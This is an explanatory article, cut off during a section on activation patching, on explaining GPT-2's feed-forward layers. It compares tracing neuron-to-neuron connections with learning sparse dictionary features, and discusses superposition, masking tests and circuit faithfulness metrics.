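# Explaining GPT-2's feed-forward layers by tracing neurons or by learning sparse features

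## GPT-2's feed-forward layers and two ways to explain them

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Like nearly all later language models, it is a transformer, a stack of blocks that each contain two layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and then a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in the blocks, but researchers understand them less well than they understand attention.

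Part of the reason is that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, made its early progress on transformers by leaving these layers out. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed toy models that had only attention layers, and reported "much less success" with feed-forward layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the smallest GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their explanation consists of 26 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Disabling any single feed-forward layer except the first did little harm, but disabling all the feed-forward layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The feed-forward layers therefore do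 something essential that this explanation, the best-known account of a GPT-2 behaviour, does not cover.

Two approaches now try to fill the gap. One traces the connections between the model's existing hidden units, its neurons. The other trains a second network to represent the layer with a larger set of units that people can hopefully interpret, and traces those instead.

### Inside GPT-2 small

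*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) describes four sizes of GPT-2. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 blocks and represents each token position with a vector of 768 numbers. The paper lists it at 117 million parameters, but the usual figure today is 124 million, which is also the figure in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026). Each block's feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons, four times the length of the vector, so the 12 layers have 36,864 neurons in total.

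The 768-number vector is the residual stream. It starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and one for its position. Every attention and feed-forward layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to the vector. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

A feed-forward layer does its work in three steps. LayerNorm first standardises the vector $x$: it subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Each neuron $i$ then takes the dot product of the result with its own input weights $w_i$, adds a bias, and passes that single number through a nonlinearity. The outcome is the neuron's activation $a_i$. Finally each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector $v_i$ of 768 numbers, and the layer adds everything up:

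$$a_i = \mathrm{GELU}\big(w_i \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x) + b_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} a_i\, v_i + c$$

The GELU nonlinearity multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero, with a shallow dip to about −0.17 in between. The sum over neurons is exact because it is the layer's ordinary matrix multiplication, written one column at a time. The input weights and output vectors of one layer total 2 × 768 × 3,072, or 4.7 million numbers, compared with 2.4 million in the attention layer next to it.

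### The layer as a memory

An influential reading of this equation comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated each neuron as one entry in a memory. The input weights are the entry's key, which matches some pattern in the text so far, and the output vector is its value, which the layer retrieves in proportion to the match. (Attention layers have keys and values of their own, which are something else, so "input weights" and "output vector" are the safer terms.)

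To test the first half of the idea, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns shared by at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. To test the second half, they multiplied each neuron's output vector by the model's output embedding to rank the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the sentence beginning that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10, the two tokens almost never matched. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

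That is far above chance, but it still leaves the great majority of neurons without such a simple explanation. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which is a lot for one memory, and they saw only the strongest activations. The layer also usually combines many memories instead of retrieving one. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron. These results come from a model other than GPT-2. It used the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative inputs to exactly zero, so "active" simply meant nonzero. GPT-2 uses GELU, which almost never outputs an exact zero, so anyone counting its active neurons has to choose a threshold. Knittel and Pfister use 0.5.

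### Why neurons, and not just any coordinates

A list of 3,072 activations is a vector that could be described in any coordinate system, but the model's own coordinates are special because GELU acts on each of them separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), GELU gives (0.84, −0.16). Rotating the inputs by 90 degrees to (1, 1), applying GELU, and rotating back gives (0.84, −0.84), so mixing the neurons changes the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a coordinate system a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for its directions. A privileged basis encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

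The 768 coordinates of the residual stream have no such special status, and neither do the coordinates of the layer's output, which the model adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. (LayerNorm complicates the argument slightly, but its learned scaling can be moved into the neighbouring weights.) However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed that individual stream coordinates in real models behave differently from random directions. It tentatively attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A side effect of the optimizer is a much weaker reason than a nonlinearity to look for meaning in a coordinate.

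Papers often blur this distinction, so the meaning of "neuron" varies between them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "neuron activations" for the layer's output vector. More seriously, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used output coordinates as the neurons. In its own experiments on subject-verb agreement, explanations built from true neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates. That comparison used Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, so the factor may not hold for GPT-2, although the argument from the nonlinearity does.

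### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons are a natural unit to study, but they can be hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons that respond to only one thing seemed rare in large language models. They explain this by superposition, in which a network has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions.

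They showed this in very small networks. In one demonstration, a network had to compress five properties of its input, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the two members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

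In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a property present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A nonlinearity with a suitable threshold can filter out this interference. But if both neighbours of an absent property are present, the absent property registers at 0.62 and can look present too. Superposition is therefore useful only when properties are sparse enough that this rarely happens. It also causes much less interference in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

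GPT-2's last feed-forward layer reads a residual stream of 768 dimensions, to which 33,792 neurons in earlier layers can write. That is 44 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has one clear meaning. Whether the neurons themselves are superposed is a separate question that the toy networks cannot settle, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged when discussing whether their results generalise to real networks. There is some evidence that part of GPT-2 avoids this problem. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, over 100 million tokens, and found that 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations, but the percentage measures how many neurons recur across models,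 not how many are interpretable.

### The two routes

The neuron approach studies the model's own neurons rather than training a new set of units. The input to a neuron is a dot product with a running sum, so a researcher can split it into one contribution from each earlier neuron, attention output and embedding. Knittel and Pfister rank these contributions by a relevance score computed from the weights and from how much each earlier unit varies. Arora and colleagues start from a prediction and work back to the neurons responsible for it. The obvious worry is polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things, because knowing how neurons affect each other is of limited use if nobody can say what they represent.

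The dictionary approach starts from superposition, the idea that activations are sums of a few properties from a very large set. If so, it should be possible to learn that set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild the activations at one point in the model from a small number of active features. A transcoder learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so that it can replace the layer. Ye and colleagues stress that each feature has the same form as a neuron, with an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that it writes. But there are usually many more features than neurons, and training keeps L0, the average number of features active on a token, low. However, the dictionary is a second network that copies GPT-2 imperfectly, and some of its interpretable features may owe more to its own training than to GPT-2. Ye and colleagues cite work in which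 SAEs produced interpretable features even from transformers with random weights.

In the literature, "explaining" a unit can mean at least three things: finding which earlier parts of the model make it fire, finding what it means (which words, topics or constructions go with high activation), and finding its effect on the output. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Many lower-layer neurons in the study by Geva and colleagues had an obvious textual pattern but an output vector that predicted nothing recognisable. Gurnee and colleagues used weights to identify neurons that switch off attention heads, and others that change how spread out the next-token probabilities are, an effect one can establish without knowing what sort of text triggers it. Knittel and Pfister's method covers only what makes a neuron fire. It can identify a few hundred upstream units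 that fix a neuron's activation without showing what the neuron means.

### Scoring an explanation

Most tests of these explanations involve a circuit, a small set of units and connections that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. The standard check is to disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. Setting the other units to zero is crude, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on a unit's usual activation. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces a unit's activation with its average over some dataset. This removes the unit's information about the current input but keeps whatever is constant across the dataset, so the choice of dataset matters. For the Mary-and-John task, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but have no correct answer.

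Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Then $m(M)$ is its value in the whole model, $m(C)$ its value when only the circuit is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when every unit is ablated. Arora and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the full model had a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit alone had 3.10, which is 0.46 lower. They divided 3.10 by 3.56 and reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The formula above gives the same 0.87 if the fully ablated model scores zero. If it scored 0.5, the faithfulness would be 2.60 / 3.06, or 0.85.

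If a model has two separate mechanisms for a task, either of which is enough, a circuit containing only one of them can still score as perfectly faithful. Completeness tests for this by ablating the circuit, keeping everything else, and applying the same formula used for faithfulness. The best score is 0, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) follows the same convention, with 1 for perfect faithfulness and 0 for perfect completeness. Wang and colleagues had used the term for a stricter requirement, that the circuit and model behave alike whichever part of the circuit one removes from both. This stricter test was justified because when they disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Their own circuit failed the test badly when they searched for the worst case,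 with a gap between circuit and model of up to 3.09.

Faithfulness scores deserve some suspicion in general. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They also showed that seemingly minor changes in method shift the scores considerably, including those for the Mary-and-John circuit. The scores depend on the test sentences too. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method found a GPT-2 circuit using sentences with the two names in one order. The circuit scored −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the other. Under the formula above, a negative score means that the circuit does worse than a model with everything ablated.

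Learned dictionaries need two more measures, reconstruction and replacement. Reconstruction is how closely the substitute matches the vector it should reproduce, often given as explained variance, where 1 is a perfect match. Replacement is how closely the whole model's predictions match the original ones when the substitute is in place. A substitute can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, because a small error in a direction that later layers depend on may change the predictions more than a large error in a direction they ignore. The full set of neurons automatically scores 1 on reconstruction because it is the layer itself. For one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, Ye and colleagues report 0.70 for an SAE and 0.64 for a transcoder. Neurons lose their advantage when the explanation must be short, since the ten most active neurons on each token reach only 0.16 on their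 own. Dictionary errors also complicate faithfulness. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) treats them as extra nodes that a circuit may include or leave out, whereas a circuit made of neurons has no such nodes.

### Why GPT-2 small, and what it lacks

GPT-2 small is a tiny and rather poor language model by 2026 standards, but researchers still use it because it is convenient and already well studied. Its weights are free to download, for example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, and it is small enough for a researcher to examine every neuron. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of where the model goes wrong on the Mary-and-John task, gives typical reasons for choosing that task: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model gets only some prompts right, and there are published circuits to compare with. Wang and colleagues likened this sort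 of work to the study of model organisms in biology. The comparison is fair but limited, since their preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, already found name-handling heads that behaved in more complicated ways.

For feed-forward layers there is a more specific reservation. Recent models such as Llama and Qwen use gated layers, in which every neuron has two sets of input weights. With LayerNorm's successor and the biases left out, the activation is

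$$a_i = (g_i \cdot x)\,\mathrm{Swish}(w_i \cdot x)$$

where Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. The nonlinearity still acts on each unit separately, so the neurons still form a privileged basis. Tracing what drives them is harder. In GPT-2 the input to a neuron splits exactly into one contribution per earlier unit, whereas a gated activation is a product of two such sums, and an earlier unit can matter through either or both. Knittel and Pfister had to ablate both pathways when they extended their method to Qwen2.5-0.5B. Reading a neuron's effect is harder too. A GPT-2 activation never falls much below −0.17, so a strongly active neuron always pushes the stream the same way along its output vector. A gated neuron can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and may push one way on some texts and the opposite way on others.

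## Finding which earlier units drive a neuron

Because the input to a GPT-2 neuron splits into one term for each earlier unit, researchers can test which terms determine whether it fires. Knittel and Pfister did this for every feed-forward neuron in all four sizes of GPT-2. They could typically freeze 90% of a neuron's inputs at their average values and still predict its activation well. But a neuron in the last layer of even the smallest model has 43,008 candidate inputs, so the remaining 10% is about 4,300 units. That may be too many to give a useful explanation of the neuron, even if they predict its activation.

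### Writing the input as a sum

The stream that a feed-forward layer reads already includes the output of the attention layer in the same block. Feed-forward outputs are sums over neurons, and attention outputs split in much the same way. At each position, each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small attention layer produces 64 numbers, a weighted average of vectors from the positions it attends to. Laid end to end, the 12 results make 768 numbers, and each one multiplies its own fixed output vector, which is a column of the layer's output matrix. Knittel and Pfister call these 768 units attention dimensions. The stream at one position is then

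$$x = \sum_s c_s\, u_s$$

where $u_s$ is the output vector of source $s$ and $c_s$ is a single number. For a neuron, $c_s$ is its activation. For an attention dimension, it is the averaged number, and for an embedding or a bias it is simply 1.

LayerNorm comes between this sum and the neuron, but most of LayerNorm is easy to deal with. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so one can subtract it from each $u_s$ in advance. The learned scale $\gamma$ can move into the neuron's input weights, giving $\tilde w_i = \gamma \odot w_i$ (a coordinate-by-coordinate product), and the learned shift $\beta$ can move into its bias, giving $\tilde b_i = b_i + w_i \cdot \beta$. Only the division remains. Writing $Z$ for the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, the number that enters GELU, called the pre-activation, is

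$$z_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\,(\tilde w_i \cdot u_s) + \tilde b_i$$

The terms add up exactly to the neuron's real input. A term is positive when the source pushes the neuron towards firing and negative when it pushes it away from firing. Wang (2026) points out in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a study of how GPT-2's components line up with each other, that $Z$ doesn't affect which terms are largest at a given position, because it is the same for all of them. $Z$ does vary between positions, which causes a problem later.

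In GPT-2 small, a last-layer neuron has 11 × 3,072 earlier neurons and 12 × 768 attention dimensions as candidate inputs, for a total of 43,008. A first-layer neuron has only 768 candidates, all attention dimensions, and the average over the whole model is 21,888. The split can show that a particular attention dimension raised a neuron's input, but not which earlier word the signal came from, because the dimension's value is already an average over positions. Knittel and Pfister leave tracing the signal back to specific words for future work.

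### Ranking the terms

The dot product $\tilde w_i \cdot u_s$ depends only on the weights, so it only has to be computed once per pair of units. Most of these dot products are close to zero. Wang measured the cosine between the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input weights for all 622,854,144 pairs of neurons in different layers of GPT-2 small. Random directions in 768 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.036, and the great majority of real pairs look like random ones. But 140,927 pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.2, where about 14 would be expected by chance, and 2,066 are above 0.5. The neurons in those 2,066 pairs also tend to vary together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

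Alignment alone is a poor guide to influence, though, because a perfectly aligned unit that never changes has no bearing on when the neuron fires. Knittel and Pfister therefore score each source by the variance of its whole term across a sample of text:

$$R_{s\to i} = (\tilde w_i \cdot u_s)^2\;\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{c_s}{Z}\right)$$

Variance suits the mean-ablation test that follows because a source that always adds the same amount acts like a bias, and replacing it with its average changes nothing. Squaring also treats strongly negative values the same as strongly positive ones, which matters for attention dimensions because they can take either sign. Embeddings, however, get no variance term and always stay in. The method needs no training, and once the variances are known, scoring a pair takes one multiplication.

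Suppose a neuron has three sources:

| Source | Dot product | Standard deviation of $c_s/Z$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.0016 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0036 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |

Ranking the sources by weight alone gives A, C, B, and ranking them by variance alone gives B, C, A. The full score gives C, B, A, so C matters most even though it comes second on each factor. If the three vary independently, the neuron's input has a total variance of 0.0152. Keeping only C preserves 66% of that variance, and the resulting input has a correlation of 0.81 (the square root of 0.66) with the real one. The correlation would be 0.49 with only B and 0.32 with only A.

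### Freezing everything else

To test the ranking, Knittel and Pfister kept the top-scoring share of each neuron's inputs and set every other $c_s$ to its average, $\bar c_s$. They then recomputed the pre-activation:

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_{s\ \text{kept}} c_s\,(\tilde w_i\cdot u_s) + \sum_{s\ \text{masked}} \bar c_s\,(\tilde w_i\cdot u_s)\Big) + \tilde b_i$$

The averages and variances came from part of the training set of MiniPile, a small, varied text collection, and the tests used part of its test set. Each neuron had its own mask, which affected only that neuron's dot product.

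They compared the masked pre-activation with the real one using ordinary correlation across tokens and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the masked pre-activation is higher on a random token where the neuron is really active than on a random token where it isn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They counted a neuron as active when its activation was above 0.5, which corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.67.

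With 10% or more of the inputs kept, both measures were consistently high across layers and model sizes. At 5%, most layers still had an AUROC above 0.9. That is a good score, but it still allows many mistakes when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 tokens in 1,000, and the masked scores for the active and inactive tokens follow normal distributions with the same spread. With an AUROC of 0.9, a threshold that catches 39 of the 50 active tokens would also flag about 140 of the 950 inactive ones. Neither measure depends on scale either. If masking halved every deviation of the neuron's input from its average, the correlation and the AUROC would both still be 1, although the activations would be wrong.

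The first layer was an exception, with fidelity falling only slightly even when just 1% of the inputs remained (about 8 attention dimensions in GPT-2 small). Knittel and Pfister attribute this to the embeddings, which dominate this layer because almost nothing else has been added to the stream yet. Because embeddings always stay in, they may also contribute to the results in later layers without counting towards the quoted shares. Wang's map makes this plausible, since it indicates that neurons at every depth align with the token embedding matrix more than chance would predict. The excess rises from 8% of neurons in the first layer to 88% in the last.

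The kept inputs came disproportionately from the layers just before the target. Knittel and Pfister mapped this at a share of 15% and found that in the GPT-2 models, layers in the upper half tended to supply inputs to a wide range of later layers, while lower layers mostly supplied nearby later layers. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL, almost no later neuron kept any inputs from the first attention layer.

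### How much the ranking adds

To test whether simpler ways of choosing inputs work as well after masking, Knittel and Pfister compared the full score with three alternatives in the middle layer of each model. Random selection was much worse, with an AUROC between roughly 0.7 and 0.86 even when a quarter of the inputs remained. Ranking by variance alone, which gives every target neuron in a layer the same list, was also clearly worse. Ranking by weights alone came close to the full score in GPT-2 small, large and XL, but was visibly worse in GPT-2 medium, especially when few inputs remained. They interpret this to mean that GPT-2 medium's units differ more in how much they vary, so the variances are more informative there.

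In GPT-2 small, then, the weights almost entirely determine which earlier units drive a neuron, at least in that middle layer. This makes Wang's map, which uses only the weights, more relevant than it might seem, although Wang stresses that it shows possible connections, not which ones are active on a given text.

Random selection is a fairly weak baseline, however, because the largest of many terms capture a lot of the variance even when the weights have no structure. If a neuron's dot products were drawn from a normal distribution and its sources varied independently and equally, the largest 10% of the terms would carry 44% of the variance, for a correlation of 0.66. The largest 5% would carry 28%, for a correlation of 0.53. If the pre-activations are roughly normal and the neuron is active 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.53 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81.

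Most of GPT-2's layers do better than this, exceeding 0.9 at the same share. But to measure the effect of trained structure, those scores should be compared with about 0.81 rather than 0.5, and with a higher value still if the sources have unequal variances. Knittel and Pfister's random baseline doesn't provide this comparison because it picks random inputs in a trained model. Running the full method on a model with shuffled weights would provide it.

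### Masking every layer at once

Testing one neuron at a time could miss small errors that might add up across thousands of neurons and break the model. Knittel and Pfister therefore also applied every mask in every feed-forward layer at once, so that errors in early layers carried through to later ones. They measured the effect on perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. (A model that always split its probability evenly among 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20.) This test also detects errors of scale, which the correlation and AUROC miss.

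When the masks removed the lowest-scoring 25% of connections, perplexity barely changed, whereas removing a random 25% already did noticeable damage. As the masks tightened, perplexity rose faster and the full score gradually lost its lead over the variance-only ranking, which amounts to pruning the same units for every neuron. The share at which this happened depended on the size of the model:

| Model | Candidate inputs to a last-layer neuron | Share at which targeted selection loses its advantage | Inputs per last-layer neuron at that share |
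|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 43,008 | between 10% and 5% | 4,300 to 2,200 |
| GPT-2 medium | 118,784 | between 10% and 5% | 11,900 to 5,900 |
| GPT-2 large | 225,280 | around 15% | about 34,000 |
| GPT-2 XL | 377,600 | around 15% | about 57,000 |

Larger models have more candidates and also seem to need a larger share of them, which would make their lists harder to read. Part of the reason may be that errors build up over more layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL compared with 12 in GPT-2 small. Depth can't fully explain the trend, since GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers as GPT-2 small and loses its advantage in the same range. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the one newer model tested, the change came earlier, between 25% and 15%, though its gated neurons make the test more demanding.

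The masks also covered only the inputs to feed-forward neurons. Attention layers still read the whole stream, so information masked from a neuron's input could reach it through a later attention layer. Knittel and Pfister acknowledge that perplexity, as an average over all kinds of text, could hide the loss of a specific ability.

### Is a tenth sparse enough to read?

For GPT-2 small, the limit is roughly 5–10% of the inputs, or 2,200 to 4,300 of the 43,008 units that feed into a last-layer neuron. That is still far more than anyone could go through by hand for one neuron, and the model has 36,864 neurons.

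Other researchers have suggested much lower limits. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes an attempt to learn features that each depend on only a few earlier ones. It compares the goal to understanding a Python function with ten inputs instead of ten thousand. The features, trained on the small model Pythia-70m, often had a hundred or more connections each, and the post predicts obvious gains in interpretability only below about 20.

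Neurons have fewer inputs to trace in models built to be sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with most weights forced to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. One of their circuits selects the single or double quote that closes a Python string. It uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components (two neurons and two attention channels) and the rest of the network. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined a neuron in another sparse model. The neuron responds to verbs of speaking and has 86 nonzero input weights, of which the study's figure shows the 20 strongest, sorted by role.

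These numbers aren't quite comparable with Knittel and Pfister's, because an input weight in a sparse model connects a neuron to one coordinate of the stream, and several earlier units may write to that coordinate. Still, the difference between 86 and 4,300 is large. Gao and colleagues also concede that their models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and GPT-2's training did not push it towards sparsity in the same way.

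Knittel and Pfister answer that only a few of the 4,300 are active at any moment. If 5% of neurons are active on a given token and 10% are relevant to the target, then about 0.5% are both, or roughly 170 of the 33,792 earlier neurons. The researchers tested this by adding a second mask, which replaced any upstream activation below the 95th percentile for its layer with an average non-firing value. The results for the middle layers hardly changed, and a cutoff at the 85th percentile gave much the same results. So a neuron's weakly active inputs contribute very little beyond what a constant could.

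This is probably the best argument that the lists can be useful, but it only shows that one could explain why a neuron fired on a particular token with perhaps a couple of hundred neurons. Another token would involve a different couple of hundred. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) made the more general point that each input to a transformer activates few neurons, but different inputs activate different ones, and together they may use all of them. A full account of when the neuron fires still needs the long list. The estimate of 170 also leaves out attention dimensions, which have no natural "off" state. If the method keeps a tenth of those too, they add another 900 or so.

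There is another reason to doubt that the long list can be reduced to a short one. Wang's 140,927 strongly aligned pairs average about four per target neuron, which is few enough to read, but they account for only about 1% of the sum of squared cosines over all pairs. Unless these strong inputs vary far more than the others, they can't determine much of what a typical neuron does. Most of the 4,300 inputs on a typical list are likely to be individually unremarkable, with alignments that chance alone could produce, since the top 10% among random directions begins at a cosine of only about 0.06.

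Gurnee and colleagues found that most neurons in their GPT-2 models have pre-activations with almost exactly the skew and kurtosis of a normal distribution. This is consistent with each pre-activation being a sum of many small, loosely related terms, though a sum of a few normally distributed terms would have the same shape. The exceptions were the neurons that recur across separately trained models, about 4% of the total in GPT-2 small. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very high. If any neurons in GPT-2 have short, readable lists of inputs, these seem the most likely candidates, but nobody appears to have checked.

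### What the lists can miss

The masking tests show that the kept inputs are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. If two groups of units carry the same information, keeping either may be enough, so a neuron's list could contain one group while the model relies equally on the other. To test necessity, one would mask the high-scoring inputs and leave the rest alone. Gao and colleagues did the equivalent for the circuits in their sparse models, and removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task. Knittel and Pfister didn't run this test, and they say their results establish only sufficiency. They also describe the shares of inputs they kept as upper bounds, since a better selection method might need fewer.

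Wang did try removing highly ranked neurons from GPT-2 small, although the targets were attention heads instead of neurons. The five targets were induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence that it has already seen once. Wang ranked all earlier neurons by how well their output vectors aligned with what these heads read, and then mean-ablated the top of the list. To measure the effect, Wang used the drop in loss when a block of random tokens appears for a second time. Removing the top 100 neurons cost 0.6% of that benefit, removing the top 300 cost 3.4%, and removing the top 1,000 cost 19.5%. Random sets of 1,000 neurons cost 0.1%. The ranking had clearly found something real, but the effect was spread over hundreds of neurons, with no small group doing most of the work. (Induction depends mainly on attention heads in any case, so it is a hard test for neurons.)

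The denominator $Z$ is a subtler problem. In the single-neuron tests it comes from the unmasked run, so the masked neuron still receives one number that depends on all 43,008 inputs. Freezing LayerNorm in this way is common, but it can cause large errors. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error at the output of GPT-2 small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the denominator frozen, and compared this with the effect of subtracting the head's output and letting the denominator change. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. The discrepancy disappeared when they fine-tuned GPT-2 small with a constant in place of the denominator. This model's loss on web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a model fine-tuned in the same way with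 LayerNorm intact.

The 49% figure is for logits, and the error for a neuron's input may be larger or smaller. Repeating the masking tests on the modified GPT-2 would be a good way to find out, because the split into terms would then have no varying denominator.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a group of neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that have much of their effect by changing the final LayerNorm's denominator. Their output vectors are large but barely favour any token over another. No feed-forward layer follows these neurons, so they don't appear on any neuron's list. But if an earlier neuron influenced later ones in the same way, its dot products with them, and therefore its scores, could be near zero. The single-neuron test wouldn't expose this underestimate, because it uses a denominator that already includes that neuron's contribution.

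The score also treats each source separately, as if sources varied independently. For two terms $t_1$ and $t_2$, the variance of the sum is actually

$$\mathrm{Var}(t_1+t_2) = R_1 + R_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(t_1,t_2)$$

and the score leaves out the covariance. Suppose two terms each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are always equal and opposite. Each scores 0.09, nine times as much as source C in the earlier example, yet together they contribute nothing. Keeping both wastes two places on the list. Keeping one and masking the other is worse, because it adds a fluctuation that the real neuron never receives.

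The ranking can also make the opposite error, leaving out small terms that have a large combined effect. Suppose 100 sources have terms with a standard deviation of 0.02 each. Each source scores 0.0004 and ranks below A, B and C. If the terms vary independently, their combined variance is 0.04, four times that of C. If they rise and fall together, it is 4, or 400 times that of C, and a list of the top three would miss almost everything that drives the neuron. The LessWrong post reports that learned features, too, are typically slightly sensitive to many earlier features, whose weak connections can add up to a large effect. The masking tests give some evidence that discarded inputs don't often move together, since fidelity at 10% would then be poor, and on average it isn't. But averages over a whole layer can hide individual neurons for which the list is badly wrong.

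The 64 dimensions inside an attention head are arbitrary because, unlike neurons, which each pass through GELU, they never pass through a nonlinearity one at a time. Rotating them, and rotating the head's output vectors to match, gives exactly the same model but changes the relevance scores. For example, if two dimensions of a head vary independently with a variance of 1, and the dot products of their output vectors with a neuron's input weights are 0.6 and 0, their scores are 0.36 and 0, so the neuron has one relevant input. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both dot products are 0.42 and both scores are 0.18, so it has two. Any count that includes attention dimensions therefore depends partly on which rotation training happened to produce. Wang's measure of alignment avoids this by treating each head as a unit. The relevance score could do the same by adding up a head's 64 terms before taking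 the variance, which would reduce the attention inputs of a last-layer neuron from 9,216 to 144.

Even a perfect list of a late neuron's inputs would not explain what the neuron means, because most of those inputs are other neurons that need explaining too. In principle, one could keep tracing inputs back to the first layer, where embeddings dominate and a neuron depends largely on the current token, so a list of tokens would describe it fairly well. But the first layer is eleven steps back from the last layer of GPT-2 small, with up to thousands of inputs at every step. Gradient attribution makes the search more manageable by starting from a single prediction and keeping only the neurons that affect it.

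## Tracing a prediction back to individual neurons

Tracing can also start from a prediction. For example, a researcher can measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", then look for the neurons responsible. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce this sort of preference almost perfectly. By contrast, Knittel and Pfister needed thousands of inputs to predict a single late neuron in GPT-2 small. Nobody seems to have published a result like Arora and colleagues' for GPT-2, so most of the evidence comes from other models.

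### From patching to gradients

The most direct test of a neuron is activation patching. It needs a second prompt that changes the answer, such as "The key to the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on the original prompt $x$, overwrites one neuron's activation with its value on the second prompt $x'$, and sees how far the preference $m$ moves:

$$E_i = m(x) - m\big(x;\ a_i \leftarrow a_i(x')\big)$$

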